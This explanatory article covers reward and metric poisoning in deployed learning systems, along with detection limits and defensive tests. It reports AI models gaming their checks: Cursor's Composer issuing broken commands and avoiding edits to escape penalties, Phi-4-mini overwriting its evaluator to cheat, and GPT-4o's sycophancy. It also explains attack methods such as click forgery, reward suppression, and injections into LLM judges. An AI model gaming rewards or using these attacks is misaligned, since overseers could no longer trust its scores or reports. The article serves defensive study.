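# Detecting poisoned reward signals and objectives in deployed learning systems, and the limits of telemetry

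## What tells a deployed learning system what to aim for, and where can that signal be changed?

Reward poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the signal a learning system uses to measure success. Many systems keep learning after release. News sites learn which stories people open, online shops learn which prices sell, and chatbots change in response to users' ratings. Each system has an objective, the quantity that its training or selection increases, and somebody has to express that objective in numbers. The number a system receives for a single action or answer is its reward. Training uses no other information about what the owners want, so anyone who can alter the rewards can steer the system towards a different goal while its software runs as designed. The system's inputs also stay genuine, unlike in data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a system learns from.

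Rewards also go wrong without an attacker, through ordinary mistakes or because the system learns a shortcut to a high score during training. An operator who notices odd behaviour has to work out whether an attack, a mistake or a shortcut caused it, often from little more than the system's records.

### A service that picks one of two articles

Suppose a news site has one prominent slot and two articles, A and B. When a reader arrives, the site shows one article and records whether the reader clicks. A click gives a reward of 1, and no click gives 0. The site's rule for choosing an article is its policy, and training adjusts the policy based on the rewards. An article's average reward is its click-through rate, as *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) notes for a similar slot on the Yahoo! front page.

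Computer scientists call this kind of learner a bandit, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines without knowing which pays best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) opens with the example of a news site choosing which article to show a reader. The learner receives a reward signal only for the article it showed, with no data on whether the same reader would have clicked on another. It therefore has to explore by sometimes showing an article that currently looks worse, in case the early results were misleading.

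Suppose 6 in 100 readers click on article A and 4 in 100 click on article B. A simple policy shows whichever article has the better average so far, except on a fixed share of visits, when it picks at random. After a few thousand readers, the averages settle near 0.06 and 0.04, and the service usually shows A. If half of A's clicks are then lost before they reach the learning program, A's average falls towards 0.03 and the service switches to B. The readers and articles haven't changed, and the program has responded correctly to the data it received.

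Services of this type are well established. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) reports that an algorithm that used information about the reader to choose articles at Yahoo! got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without that information. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which picks stories for the MSN homepage and its tens of millions of users. In one segment of that page, click-through was more than 25% higher than with the order that human editors had chosen.

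### Reward models, verifiers and selection metrics

Clicks are one case of user feedback, which is cheap and plentiful but only loosely tied to quality. Ratings are another, and so are traces of what people do with an answer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, and puts out an updated model as often as every five hours. (RL is reinforcement learning, the general name for training on rewards.)

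If the news service also wrote a summary of each article, clicks would be weak evidence of whether the summary was any good. Developers of language models address this problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Under the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The developers then train the policy, here the language model itself, to raise its average score minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes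 the reward model as a lossy compression because it reduces many human considerations to one number. Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model, and the rewards then inherit that model's blind spots.

When answers are either right or wrong, a program called a verifier can check them and supply the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) sorts verifiers into those that compare a final answer with a key, those that run the response (for example, by running tests on a computer program), and those that ask a language model to judge. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to one question and the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0. Each answer's push on the model is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 answers out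 of 8 pass, each passing answer gets a push of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all 8 are wrong but the verifier passes one by mistake, that answer gets about +2.6. A single false pass on a hard question therefore moves the model more than a correct answer on an easier one. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

The remaining kind of signal is used to choose between whole versions of a system. Before a release, people or automated scripts compare candidates on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or a business measure, and keep the one that does best. Cursor runs each new Composer model through a set of evaluations and deploys it only if the results are good. MSN adopted the Decision Service after A/B tests, in which the operator sends random shares of traffic to two versions and compares the results. Because only the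 versions that score well are kept, the selection metric shapes the system over many releases much as a reward does, even though no training step uses it.

### From one click to a changed model

The Decision Service is documented in enough detail to trace how a single click reaches its model. When a reader's request arrives, the service picks an article, partly at random. Under an event number, it records what it knew about the reader, the article it showed, and the probability that its policy would show that article. If the reader clicks, the browser sends the reward back separately with the same event number. A joining program waits for a set time, ten minutes at MSN, and attaches the reward to the earlier record. If no reward has arrived by then, it fills in a default, such as 0. The learner uses the completed record to update the model, and MSN's web servers fetch the latest model every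 five minutes.

An attacker can manipulate the clicks themselves, since at MSN they come straight from readers' browsers, on machines that Microsoft does not control. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical travel assistant that learns from star ratings. A network of fake accounts gives the assistant five stars whenever it picks a particular fraudulent airline seller and one star when it picks an honest one. The attacker needs no more access than a customer has. In RLHF, the people who compare answers are similarly placed to manipulate the signal.

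Rewards can also be changed on their way to the learner. A missing click is recorded as a default 0, so someone who can only delete messages can still change rewards, and so can a faulty network. The timing of rewards also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues took real MSN data and let clicks on the two most popular articles reach the learner before the rest, the system predicted during training that its new policy would perform 1.3 times as well as the policy did on later data.

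The recorded probability deserves particular care, because the learner divides each reward by it. Without that correction, an article that the policy rarely shows would look unpopular merely for want of showings. The estimated value of any policy is

(1/N) × the sum of r/p over those records where the policy would have shown the same article,

with N the number of records, r the reward and p the probability. MSN explored on 33% of requests. With only two articles that would give the current favourite a probability of 0.835 and the other 0.165, so a click on the favourite would count as 1.2 clicks and a click on the other as about 6. A forged click on the rarely shown article is worth about five times as much to the forger. An altered probability does damage with every click genuine: when Agarwal and colleagues simulated editors overriding the service's choice in 10% of the training records,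 so that the stored probabilities no longer matched the stored articles, predicted performance was off by a factor of three.

The signal can also be changed in the code that turns an event into a number, or in that code's settings. These define what counts as a click, how long to wait for one and what a missing one is worth. One line in a configuration file can reverse the meaning of a reward. Zhang and colleagues mention redefining success from the web's standard code for "OK" to its code for "not found". Verifiers are just as sensitive to their settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers, which differed only in how they were written. Nobody had attacked those checkers. A wrong answer key has the same effect as a wrong checker.

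In systems trained by RLHF, an attacker can also target the reward model by corrupting the comparisons it was trained on or altering its weights file. Either attack affects every answer the reward model later scores, whereas a single fake click affects one record.

The selection metric can lead to a bad release even if training went as planned, and in April 2025 both the metric and the training went wrong at OpenAI. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users absurdly. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage of that explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal. Some testers had found the model slightly off before the launch. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI,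 favourable user evaluations in A/B tests persuaded the company to release it anyway. The A/B tests relied on the same kind of user approval as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to exposing its fault. Someone who wanted a worse version released could target such a test directly. This would be metric poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a score that people or programs use to choose a version.

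Finally, an attacker can leave all of these alone and edit the trained model directly. Zhang and colleagues list three places to do this: the pipeline that delivers updates, the store from which servers fetch models, and the memory of the running machine. In the news example, the click records would be collected and scored correctly and would still favour A, but the servers would use a model that put B in the slot. No check on the rewards can catch this, because the attacker changed the model's behaviour without changing the rewards.

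### Attackers, accidents and the system itself

The same wrong objective can have different causes. An outside attacker chooses the change, can keep it small, and can adjust it after learning what the operator monitors. An accidental change isn't designed to avoid detection, but it can be just as hard to detect.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the effects of one reward signal through several generations of models. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward meant to encourage that style unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets the company later audited. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without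 that personality. OpenAI's explanation is that rewarded habits can spread beyond the setting in which they were rewarded, particularly when developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. Neither the evaluations nor the training measures showed a sudden change. OpenAI investigated after users and staff complained, and GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time it found the cause. The goblins were harmless, but a harmful habit would have spread the same way, from a narrow reward to general behaviour within months.

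A system can also go wrong through its own optimisation. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a shift towards outputs that raise the proxy reward used in training while lowering the true objective, which is what the developers want. Cursor's model Composer did this in two ways. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits had fallen and changed the reward function.

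In both cases the scoring worked as written. Tampering changes the scoring itself, which becomes possible once a system has access to the machine that evaluates it. Gupta and Joshi report a laboratory experiment that deliberately let Phi-4-mini, a small language model, overwrite its own evaluator during training. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts, and only 1.2% of its answers were correct. Other models in their survey cheated far less, or never.

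These causes can overlap. Asking clarifying questions raised Composer's reward because of a quirk that Cursor's engineers had put in the reward function by mistake, but an attacker could plant a similar quirk for a model to learn to exploit during training. An operator therefore cannot identify the cause from a deployed system's odd behaviour alone. The remedy still depends on the cause, because an operator can correct a mistaken setting once, but an intruder who still has access can undo the correction.

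### What the records contain

Telemetry is the set of measurements an operator records from a running system, such as rewards, outputs, user feedback, errors and configuration changes. The Decision Service records more than most systems. Besides each choice, it stores which model made it, the order in which the learner processed events, and each reset of the learning rate, so that engineers can replay a run exactly. Agarwal and colleagues say that few systems fully support this. Many record the article that appeared on the page after any changes by editors or business rules, but not the one the policy chose. Zhang and colleagues want operators to log much more about provenance, including who submitted each piece of feedback and with what authority, who changed a scoring rule, and who signed each model update. These logs may not be trustworthy either, since an intruder may be able to alter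 them too.

The most important limit of even a complete log is that it records the reward the system received, not the reward it should have received. It also has no reward for the article the reader did not see. A logged 0 may mean that the reader was uninterested or that a message was lost or blocked, and a logged 1 may come from a person or a script. A click does not show whether the reader was glad to have clicked. MSN got some evidence on this by watching other measures, such as the number of visits per reader and their length, which held steady or improved while clicks rose.

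That gap also affects the safeguards. The Decision Service can estimate from its log how a different policy would have performed, and an operator could use this estimate to withdraw a policy that falls behind a trusted baseline. However, the estimate is unbiased only with respect to the logged rewards. If half of A's clicks are missing from the log, a correctly working safeguard will flag a policy favouring A as underperforming and recommend B.

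## How does poisoning the reward differ from poisoning the training data?

When a system learns from fixed examples, as a spam filter does from labelled emails, training usually means solving this problem:

choose the model f that minimises E[loss(f(x), y)] over examples (x, y) from D.

Here x is an email, y is its correct label, f(x) is the model's answer, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong answer. D is the distribution of the examples, meaning how often each kind of email and label turns up, and E is the average. The learner looks for the model with the lowest average penalty. Data poisoning changes D but leaves the loss unchanged. If an attacker supplies 1% of the emails, the learner minimises its average penalty over a mixture of 99% genuine and 1% planted emails.

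A system that learns from rewards solves a different problem:

choose the policy π that maximises E[r(s, a)] over the situations s that the system meets and the actions a that π chooses.

In the news service, s is a reader's visit, a is the article shown, and r is the click reward. The learner looks for the policy that earns the highest average reward. Reward poisoning replaces r with another function, r′. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes a task by its situations, actions, the chances that each action leads to each next situation, the starting point, the weight on later rewards, and the reward function. The attacked task differs from the original only in the reward function.

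In practice, the two kinds of poisoning overlap more than the notation suggests. A penalty is a negative reward, so flipping an email's label also changes the score a given answer receives. A reward is also a piece of data. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) write each training record as a situation, an action, a reward plus whatever the attacker added to it, and the next situation. They call this "a standard data poisoning attack setting".

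Reward poisoning corrupts the grades a system receives for what it did, or whatever produces those grades. A grade doesn't specify what the system should have done instead, whereas a label in training data gives the right answer regardless of what the model answered.

### Consequences of changing the reward

An attacker who poisons the reward can leave every input genuine. In the attacks that Xu and colleagues study, the situations and actions in the log are real, and only the reward is false. Some standard defences fail against such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that filters for poisoned training data rely on bad examples looking different from normal ones. A filter that looks for odd emails or odd readers finds nothing if only the grades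 are wrong. Comparing a dataset's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher posted doesn't help either if the attacker changed the scoring code and left the dataset alone.

Genuine inputs don't prove that someone attacked the reward, though, because the emails are also genuine when an attacker flips a spam filter's labels. Some reward poisoning also requires fake inputs. For example, a program must pose as a reader before it can click on articles, and its visits appear in the log.

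One altered rule can affect every later update. Suppose the news service has a million visits a day. An attacker using false clicks has to corrupt 10,000 records a day to reach 1% of them, while someone with permission to edit the scoring code can reach all of them, that day and the next, by changing one line. Data poisoning can also last a long time. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a model survived when later users trained it further on their own data.

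The clean-up differs more clearly. After data poisoning, investigators can search for the bad examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique, poison forensics, that traces an attack to the malicious items in the training set. An altered scoring rule leaves no bad subset to find, because every record went through the same rule. But the underlying events are real, so operators can score them again with the correct rule and retrain if they kept the events and not just the final rewards.

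A policy that generates its own training samples can amplify an error. Suppose the news service never explores and always shows the article with the better average. Article A has 60 clicks from 1,000 showings, and B's average is 0.04. If an attacker now blocks every click on A, its average falls below 0.04 after just over 500 more showings, with about 30 clicks blocked. The service switches to B and never shows A again, so A's average stays wrong even if the attacker leaves. In a fixed archive of 10,000 showings of A, losing 30 of its 600 clicks would only lower the average from 0.06 to 0.057. Most of the harm in the live service comes from no longer showing A. If the service explored, genuine clicks would soon lift A's average back above B's once the attacker left.

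Xu and colleagues say their attacks exploit the risk that a learner under attack will try the alternatives too rarely and settle on an inferior policy. They also assume that the learner is efficient, meaning it ends up close to the best policy and spends little time on others. This makes its behaviour under attack easier to predict, because it will settle on whichever policy scores best under the false rewards. A better training algorithm therefore does not by itself protect against these attacks.

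The amplification doesn't occur in all reward poisoning. Banihashem and colleagues study a learner that works offline from a complete reward function that the attacker has already changed, so there is no loop. Amplification can also occur without an attack on the reward, when developers train a model on its own earlier answers.

Finally, poisoning the reward corrupts the usual measure of success. Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward and J′(π) its average corrupted reward. A learner that fully succeeds under attack finds the policy with the highest J′. This policy's J can't be higher than that of the policy the learner would have found without the attack, and it may be far lower. Its J′ is at least as high, though, so any comparison of the two that relies on the corrupted rewards will favour the policy learned under attack or show a tie.

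Banihashem and colleagues give an example with four states, where the system can only move left or right. The best policy has a true score of 0.34. Under attack, the system learns a policy that scores 0.11 on the corrupted rewards and −0.42 on the true ones. The attacker makes sure that, on the corrupted rewards, this policy scores at least 0.1 more than every other fixed policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). The original best policy therefore scores at most about 0.01 on the corrupted rewards. An operator's graph would show a drop from 0.34 to 0.01 or lower, and then a climb to 0.11 that would look like successful training even though the system was learning the wrong behaviour.

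So the recorded score may or may not rise. In the earlier example of A's missing clicks, the service's recorded click rate falls from 0.06 to 0.04. If fake clicks instead push B's rate to 0.09, the recorded rate rises from 0.06 to 0.09, while the rate among real readers falls to 0.04. These figures ignore exploration. An operator who only watches for falling scores would detect the deletion but not the fake clicks.

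Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning that degrades a classifier's overall performance usually shows up in standard metrics such as accuracy. Operators can detect it this way if they measure accuracy on test examples the attacker hasn't altered. A system that learns from rewards likewise needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the suspect signal.

### Cases near the boundary

Flipping preference labels poisons both the training data and the reward. The reward model is trained on those labels and then supplies the reward r, so corrupt labels produce a corrupt r.

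The effect of flipping preference labels depends on which labels the attacker chooses. Suppose people prefer one type of answer to another 88% of the time, which is a lead of 2 points under the Bradley–Terry model. Flipping 10% of all labels at random lowers the recorded preference to about 80% and the lead to 1.4 points, but the preferred type still scores higher. Now suppose that 1% of comparisons involve an answer that mentions a particular company. An attacker who flips all of those labels and no others can reverse the preference on that subject with a tenth as many changes, provided the reward model can learn to treat the subject separately. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that poisoned human feedback can also plant a word that switches off a model's restrictions.

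Flipping labels in a spam filter's training set is ordinary data poisoning, since it corrupts the examples and no reward is involved. But Vassilev and colleagues describe how a classifier that recognises harmful text can serve as the reward for training a second model, one that writes prompts to get round a chatbot's restrictions. Flipping labels in that classifier's training set would also poison the reward. Whether labels define an objective depends on how people use the classifier, and they may only decide that long after collecting the labels.

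Poisoning a benchmark is a form of metric poisoning. The developers keep the version v with the highest score m(v), and the attacker replaces m. This gives the attacker less immediate influence than reward poisoning because it can only change which existing version is selected. If a company has five candidates, the worst a single choice can do is release the weakest of them. The effect can build up if the company uses the score to adjust settings over many rounds, or builds each new version on the last winner. If the company trains directly on the score, the metric becomes a reward. Leaking the test answers into the training data also makes a benchmark useless, but it corrupts the examples without changing the scoring.

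An injected instruction can change a system's goal without any learning. An AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser) may read a page containing hidden instructions and follow them instead of its user's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It isn't reward poisoning, because it changes neither the reward nor the model's weights.

The effects can still last. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks by how long they take to play out: within one call to the model, within one session, across sessions through the agent's stored memory, or through the training data and weights. Chu cites an attack that used only ordinary queries and planted false entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. An operator can remove a goal planted in memory by clearing the memory, but this doesn't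 remove a bad goal the model learned in training.

Prompt injection becomes reward poisoning if the instruction reaches a language model acting as a judge. Text hidden in an answer may cause the judge to give it a high grade, and training on that grade then builds the effect into the trained model's weights. The repair for an injection therefore depends on which model reads the text.

Honest misspecification is the case in which the designers themselves wrote down the wrong objective. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, provide a way to measure the resulting error. They compare the value that the agent's objective assigns to a course of events with the value its designer would assign, and define misalignment as the average size of the gap:

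misalignment = E[ |designer's value − agent's value| ].

The average is over the events that follow when the agent acts. Before comparing the two, Everitt and Hutter rescale both to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so that doubling every reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

This formula does not refer to an attacker. An engineer's typo and an intruder's edit that produce the same reward function also produce the same misalignment and give the learner the same incentive to misbehave. Only the intruder's edit is reward poisoning, because the term requires intent.

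### Where NIST's taxonomy puts these cases

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. They use "poisoning" for attacks during training, including attacks on released systems that keep learning. One of their real examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within 24 hours of its launch in 2016. Their two main kinds of poisoning are data poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training data, and model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters.

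Neither the index of attack types nor the glossary in Vassilev and colleagues' report has an entry for reward poisoning. According to the report's web page, NIST plans to correct an error on the page where the index begins. Vassilev and colleagues classify the borderline cases as follows.

| Case | Is it reward poisoning? | Vassilev and colleagues' category | Where a defender should look first |
|---|---|---|---|
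| Flipped preference labels | Yes, by means of data poisoning | Data poisoning | The labels and the people who supplied them |
| Flipped labels in a classifier | No, unless the classifier supplies a reward | Data poisoning (label flipping) | The training examples |
| Edited reward rule | Yes | Unclear | The history of the scoring code and its settings |
| Poisoned benchmark | No, it is metric poisoning | No entry in the index | The test questions, answer key and scoring program |
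| Injected instruction | No, unless it reaches a judge that gives rewards | Indirect prompt injection | The text the model read, and any stored memory |
| Honest misspecification | No | Outside the taxonomy's scope | The reward function and its design |

NIST and researchers differ mostly in what they call attacks on preference labels. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on human feedback as data poisoning, and Xu and colleagues likewise treat reward poisoning as a form of data poisoning. Banihashem and colleagues define their attack by the change to the reward function, though they describe their work as closely related to data poisoning. A defender who counts feedback as data loses little by using NIST's classification.

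The edited reward rule is a more serious gap. The glossary's entry on poisoning describes model poisoning as modifying the training process, which would cover a change to the scoring code. But its separate entry on model poisoning requires control of the model's parameters, which a person editing the scoring code may not have. Vassilev and colleagues also list control of source code, such as the random number generator and third-party libraries, as something an attacker might have, but only for predictive systems such as spam filters. They omit it from the corresponding list for systems that generate text or images. They also leave attacks on the computers that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity, and someone could argue that a changed configuration file belongs there.

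These distinctions affect what gets checked. A company that follows the two main categories might have one team verify its training data and another verify that nobody has tampered with the model file. If an intruder changes the program that computes the rewards, both teams can do their jobs properly and find nothing wrong, because the data are genuine and the model file is exactly what the training run produced. Someone also has to be responsible for checking the reward program.

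## How much must rewards be changed, and can a statistical test see it?

An attacker with access to the rewards may not have to change them by much. Suppose the news service now gives a reward of 1 when a reader finishes an article and 0 otherwise, and that 60% of readers finish article A while 50% finish B, so the true mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. Lowering A's mean or raising B's by just over 0.1 makes B look better. An attacker who can do both needs to move each mean by only a little over 0.05. Lowering A's mean by 0.1 means changing the reward from 1 to 0 for one in six of the readers who finished it.

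An attacker makes the smallest total change by lowering only A's rewards, even though splitting the change between A and B alters each reward less. Suppose the service picks an article at random on 1% of a million visits. Once it prefers B, it shows A on only about 5,000 of those million visits, so taking 0.1 off each of A's rewards makes a total change of about 500. Adding 0.1 to each of B's rewards instead means changing the rewards on the other 995,000 visits, for a total of about 99,500. Moving both by 0.05 makes a total change of 50,000. Most published attacks on bandits therefore suppress the rewards of the competing options, a pattern that *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

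### Thresholds for longer tasks

Each visit to the news service is a separate decision, but in many tasks an action also affects the situations that follow. The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, the kind of task that Banihashem and colleagues describe, with its states, actions, chances of moving from one state to the next, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards: a reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as one now, a reward two steps ahead γ² times as much, and so on. The value of taking action a in state s is then

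Q\*(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the best action in the next state,

and the best policy takes the action with the highest Q\* in every state.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates it after each reward. The attacker knows the task, can read the learner's table, and can raise or lower each reward by up to Δ. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy on all but a finite number of steps.

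If Δ is small enough, the attack must fail. Adding Δ to every reward raises a Q-value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which comes to Δ/(1 − γ), and no other pattern of changes can raise it further in the long run. At most, the attacker can push the best action's value down by this amount and a rival's value up by the same amount. The best action therefore stays ahead if its lead is more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), which gives a lower threshold of

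(1 − γ) × lead / 2.

Zhang and colleagues state two versions of it. If Δ is below the threshold for the smallest lead in any state, the learner ends up with the correct policy in every state. If Δ is below only the threshold for the state where the target policy is hardest to impose, the learner's policy will continue to differ from the target in at least one state, but the learner may not find the best policy either.

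They also prove an upper threshold, above which an attack exists that works:

(1 + γ)/2 × the largest lead that the attacker has to overcome.

For the two articles, γ is 0 because no visit affects later ones, and both thresholds equal half the lead, or 0.05, which matches the opening calculation. At γ = 0.9 with the same lead, the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one, and neither theorem covers the range between them.

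Their running example has five positions in a row. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, and the attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. With γ = 0.9, an attack fails if Δ is below 0.0069 and can succeed if Δ is above 0.132. In simulation, attacks with Δ = 0.1 also succeeded, so the upper threshold overstates what an attacker needs.

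The lower threshold suggests designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin, a defence that Zhang and colleagues mention. This only helps if the amount by which the attacker can change a reward stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten widens the margins tenfold, but it also makes a forged click add ten times as much reward.

### Attackers who respond to the learner

Some attacks follow a fixed rule, in which the change to a reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. This is equivalent to replacing the reward function once, as an intruder could by editing a scoring rule. In an adaptive attack, the change also depends on the learner's current estimates.

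A fixed attack can be slow because it has to wait for the learner to reach the states that matter. Suppose the learner picks one of two actions at random on 10% of its steps, so it goes against its current preference 5% of the time. If it needs four such steps in a row to reach a state, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000. With ten steps, the probability is about 1 in 10 trillion. The waiting time can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker can use the rewards along the way to draw the learner towards those states, so that the wait grows only polynomially (as the square of the number of states, for example).

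In simulation, Zhang and colleagues lengthened the row of positions from 3 to 12 and allowed large changes to the rewards. The time taken by the best fixed attack they found grew exponentially, while the time taken by adaptive attacks grew in proportion to the length. When changes were limited to 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. Their proof that adaptive attacks take polynomial time holds only if the attacker can make large changes and wants to control few states. For fixed attacks, they prove only that an exponential number of steps is enough, so a faster fixed attack may exist.

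Outsiders can rarely read a learner's table of estimates, but an attacker may not need to. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines an attacker as adaptive if it uses the learner's past interactions. Anyone can collect some of this information from a news site by visiting it repeatedly and noting which articles it shows.

### A condition based on total cost

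Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each change. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the total change over T episodes. It calls a task attackable if an attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in a share of episodes that approaches 100% as T grows, while the average change per episode approaches zero. The attack must work against every "no-regret" learner, meaning any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero.

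Their result covers linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of a list of features that describe each state and action. The attacker looks for false reward weights that meet three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action beats every other action by at least a margin ε.
- The target policy's own actions keep their true rewards.
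- The weights stay within a fixed size.

Let ε\* be the largest margin that these conditions allow. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the task is attackable if and only if ε\* is greater than 0. The second condition keeps the total change to the rewards small, because the attacker changes nothing whenever the learner does what the attacker wants. Finding ε\* is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions.

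Whether the two-article task is attackable depends on the features. If the learner estimates A and B separately, an attacker can lower A's reward below 0.5 without affecting B's, so the task is attackable. Suppose instead that the learner assumes reward is proportional to a single relevance score, which is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and that the true multiplier is 1. To keep B's reward at 0.5, the attacker has to leave the multiplier at 1, which leaves A's reward at 0.6. B's largest possible margin over A is therefore −0.1, and no attack can succeed with only a small change to the rewards.

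Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks: running on two legs, driving up a hill and balancing a pendulum. Because these tasks aren't linear, the researchers first trained a model to find an approximate linear description of each. They collected 100 descriptions of each task that the condition classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. In the vulnerable ones, the attacker produced the intended behaviour 97% to 100% of the time. In the robust ones, the attacker failed 88% to 93% of the time, so up to 12% of the "robust" verdicts were wrong by this measure. The same task could also receive either verdict, depending on which linear description the training produced, so an operator would be unwise to rely on one favourable verdict.

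"Robust" here also means only that a successful attack requires an amount of tampering that grows at least in proportion to T. That requirement may deter an attacker who has to forge clicks one at a time, but not one who can edit the scoring code. In the single-score example, reversing the sign of every reward gives A −0.6 and B −0.5, so B scores higher.

An operator can also build a learner that tolerates a limited attack without trying to detect it. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, modify Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm that draws a plausible value for each option from the evidence so far and picks the option with the highest draw. If the attacker's total change is at most C, they add C/(k + 1) to the estimate for an option that the learner has tried k times. This bonus cancels the worst underestimate the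 attacker could have caused, so the learner will try a good article again even if the attacker has suppressed it. The learner explores more as a result, and the bound on its total loss of reward grows in proportion to C.

If the operator doesn't know C, Xu and colleagues recommend setting it to √(T ln N / N) for N options over T rounds. For two articles and a million visits, this is about 590, which is more than the total change of 500 in the opening example. A rule that took 0.1 off each of A's rewards would reach 590 after about 5,900 showings of A, and beyond that point the algorithm has no useful guarantee.

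### Comparing an article with its own past

Detection instead involves looking for signs of the change in the rewards themselves. If nothing about an article or its readers changes, its rewards all come from the same distribution, so their average should settle as showings accumulate and move no more than chance allows. A test of homogeneity checks whether the rewards do come from the same distribution. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) adapts one to bandits.

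After each showing, the test puts an interval around the article's average so far. With n rewards recorded for the article, the interval extends on each side by

β(n) = √[ (2σ²/n) × ln(π²Nn² / 3δ) ],

where N is the number of articles, σ measures the noise in a single reward, and δ is the false-alarm probability that the operator will accept. The intervals narrow as n grows. Without an attack, all of an article's intervals, early and late, should contain its true mean, so they should have at least one point in common. The test raises an alarm when they don't. Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of any false alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

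For rewards of 0 and 1, σ can be set at ½. With two articles and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.097 after 1,000 showings and 0.034 after 10,000. Suppose A averages 0.6 after 10,000 honest showings, so its interval runs from 0.566 to 0.634. An attacker then starts deleting a quarter of A's successes, which lowers its current rate to 0.45. Leaving chance fluctuations aside, the test raises an alarm after just under 7,000 more showings, when A's overall average has fallen to about 0.54. The service would still prefer A, because B's average is 0.5. Any other pattern of changes that lowered A's average from 0.6 to 0.5 after those 10,000 showings would also leave the intervals with no overlap and trigger the alarm.

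This example shows that the test caught earlier attacks because they pushed down the rewards of competing options aggressively, by amounts that varied as the learner's estimates changed. An option's rewards therefore no longer looked like draws from one distribution. Wang and colleagues report that in simulations with 10 or 30 options and up to 20,000 rounds, the test detected a well-known attack from 2018 "with a high probability". They also prove that, for two widely used bandit algorithms, any attack that reliably succeeds with little total change to the rewards has some chance of being caught, and that this chance grows with the true lead of the better option. The simulated rewards all came from fixed bell curves, so the results are little evidence of how often the test would raise false alarms on live traffic. Attacks that stay within the test's limits can still succeed in some instances.

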